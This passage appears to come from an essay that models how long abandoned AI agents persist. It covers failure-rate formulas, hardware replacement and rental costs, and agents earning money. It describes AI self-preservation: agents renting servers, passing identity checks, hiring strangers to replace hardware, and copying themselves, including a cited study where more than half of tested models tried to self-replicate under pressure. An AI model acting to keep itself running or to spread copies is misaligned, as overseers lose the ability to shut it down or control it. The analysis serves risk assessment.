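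### Replacing a broken machine

A computer that has stopped can't order its own replacement. The agent would need a second machine that is still working, or it would have to act on a warning such as a drive's health readings. Suppose two machines run the same agent, and whenever one stops, the other has it replaced after an average wait of w years. The mean time until both are down at once is

3/(2h) + 1/(2h²w).

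| Average wait for a replacement | Mean time until both are down |
|---|---|
| Never replaced | 6 years |
| 1 year | 14 years |
| 2 months | 54 years |
| 1 month | 102 years |

Two machines, each replaced two months after it fails, would outlast a thousand machines that nobody replaces, as long as replacements keep arriving and no shared cause stops both.

Cost is a minor obstacle to replacing a small computer. Replacing an $80 board at each stop, with one stop every four years, costs $20 a year per machine. At the same rate, replacing a desktop with a graphics card, at an assumed $2,500, would cost $625 a year, and more while the 2026 memory shortage lasts.

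An agent could also rent hardware. Air and colleagues put the price of a data-centre card that can run the smaller Qwen models at $1 to $2 an hour, so a $10,000 account would last 7 to 14 months. Renting could become much more expensive. Clark reports an argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a card able to do a software engineer's work should rent for over $250,000 a year, 15 times the current price. An abandoned agent would then bid against businesses that earn money from the same cards.

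Some agents might earn enough to cover their own costs. *Personality self-replicators* reports that people have had agents try to earn money through prediction markets, gig work and job applications. It says that many of these attempts fail and some succeed, but that hype makes the results hard to judge. AISI tests whether agents can buy computing power from a cloud provider and pass the identity checks that financial services require.

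Those skills are enough to rent a server, but replacing a broken computer at home also requires a delivery address and someone to get into the house, connect the new machine and install the agent. The agent could try to hire a stranger for this, though a locked, empty house makes that much harder. None of these evaluations tested whether an agent can get a physical computer replaced.

Most of a desktop's estimated hazard comes from failed restarts, and many of those machines would run again if someone pressed the power button, so a new part often isn't needed. In a colocation facility, an agent with a second machine elsewhere might be able to ask the technicians to do this, provided the facility accepted the request as coming from its customer.

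The easiest replacement for a small home computer is a rented virtual server. Some hosting services are free, and their staff deal with broken parts. An agent that moved to a virtual server would no longer be self-hosted, and its lifespan would depend on its accounts instead of on any single machine.

### Carrying on and acting to stay running

Copies and replacement hardware require an agent that acts to preserve itself, or a person who does so for it. Ashita Orbis describes a laptop agent whose last status file listed its stagnation level as zero and its progress as continuous. Once its subscription had lapsed, the agent had no model with which to plan a renewal. For an agent that only continues its task, with no one acting to preserve it, b is zero and the hardware limit applies in full.

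It is unclear how many agents would behave differently. In the 2026 tests, researchers instructed the models to copy themselves. AISI has not yet found evidence of models trying to do so spontaneously, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. But Air and colleagues cite a study in which more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves when they had access to a group of servers and were under pressure to keep a service running. An owner could also tell an agent to keep itself going, perhaps without thinking about what that might involve.

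Even if few agents copy themselves, those that do tend to make up a growing share of the agents still running. Suppose owners abandon 1,000 agents on machines with a failure hazard of 0.25 a year, and one agent makes copies at a rate of 0.5 a year. Of the other 999, about 82 are still running after ten years and 7 after twenty. The copying agent's line dies out half the time, but its expected size is 12 machines after ten years and 148 after twenty. The two expected numbers are equal after about 14 years.
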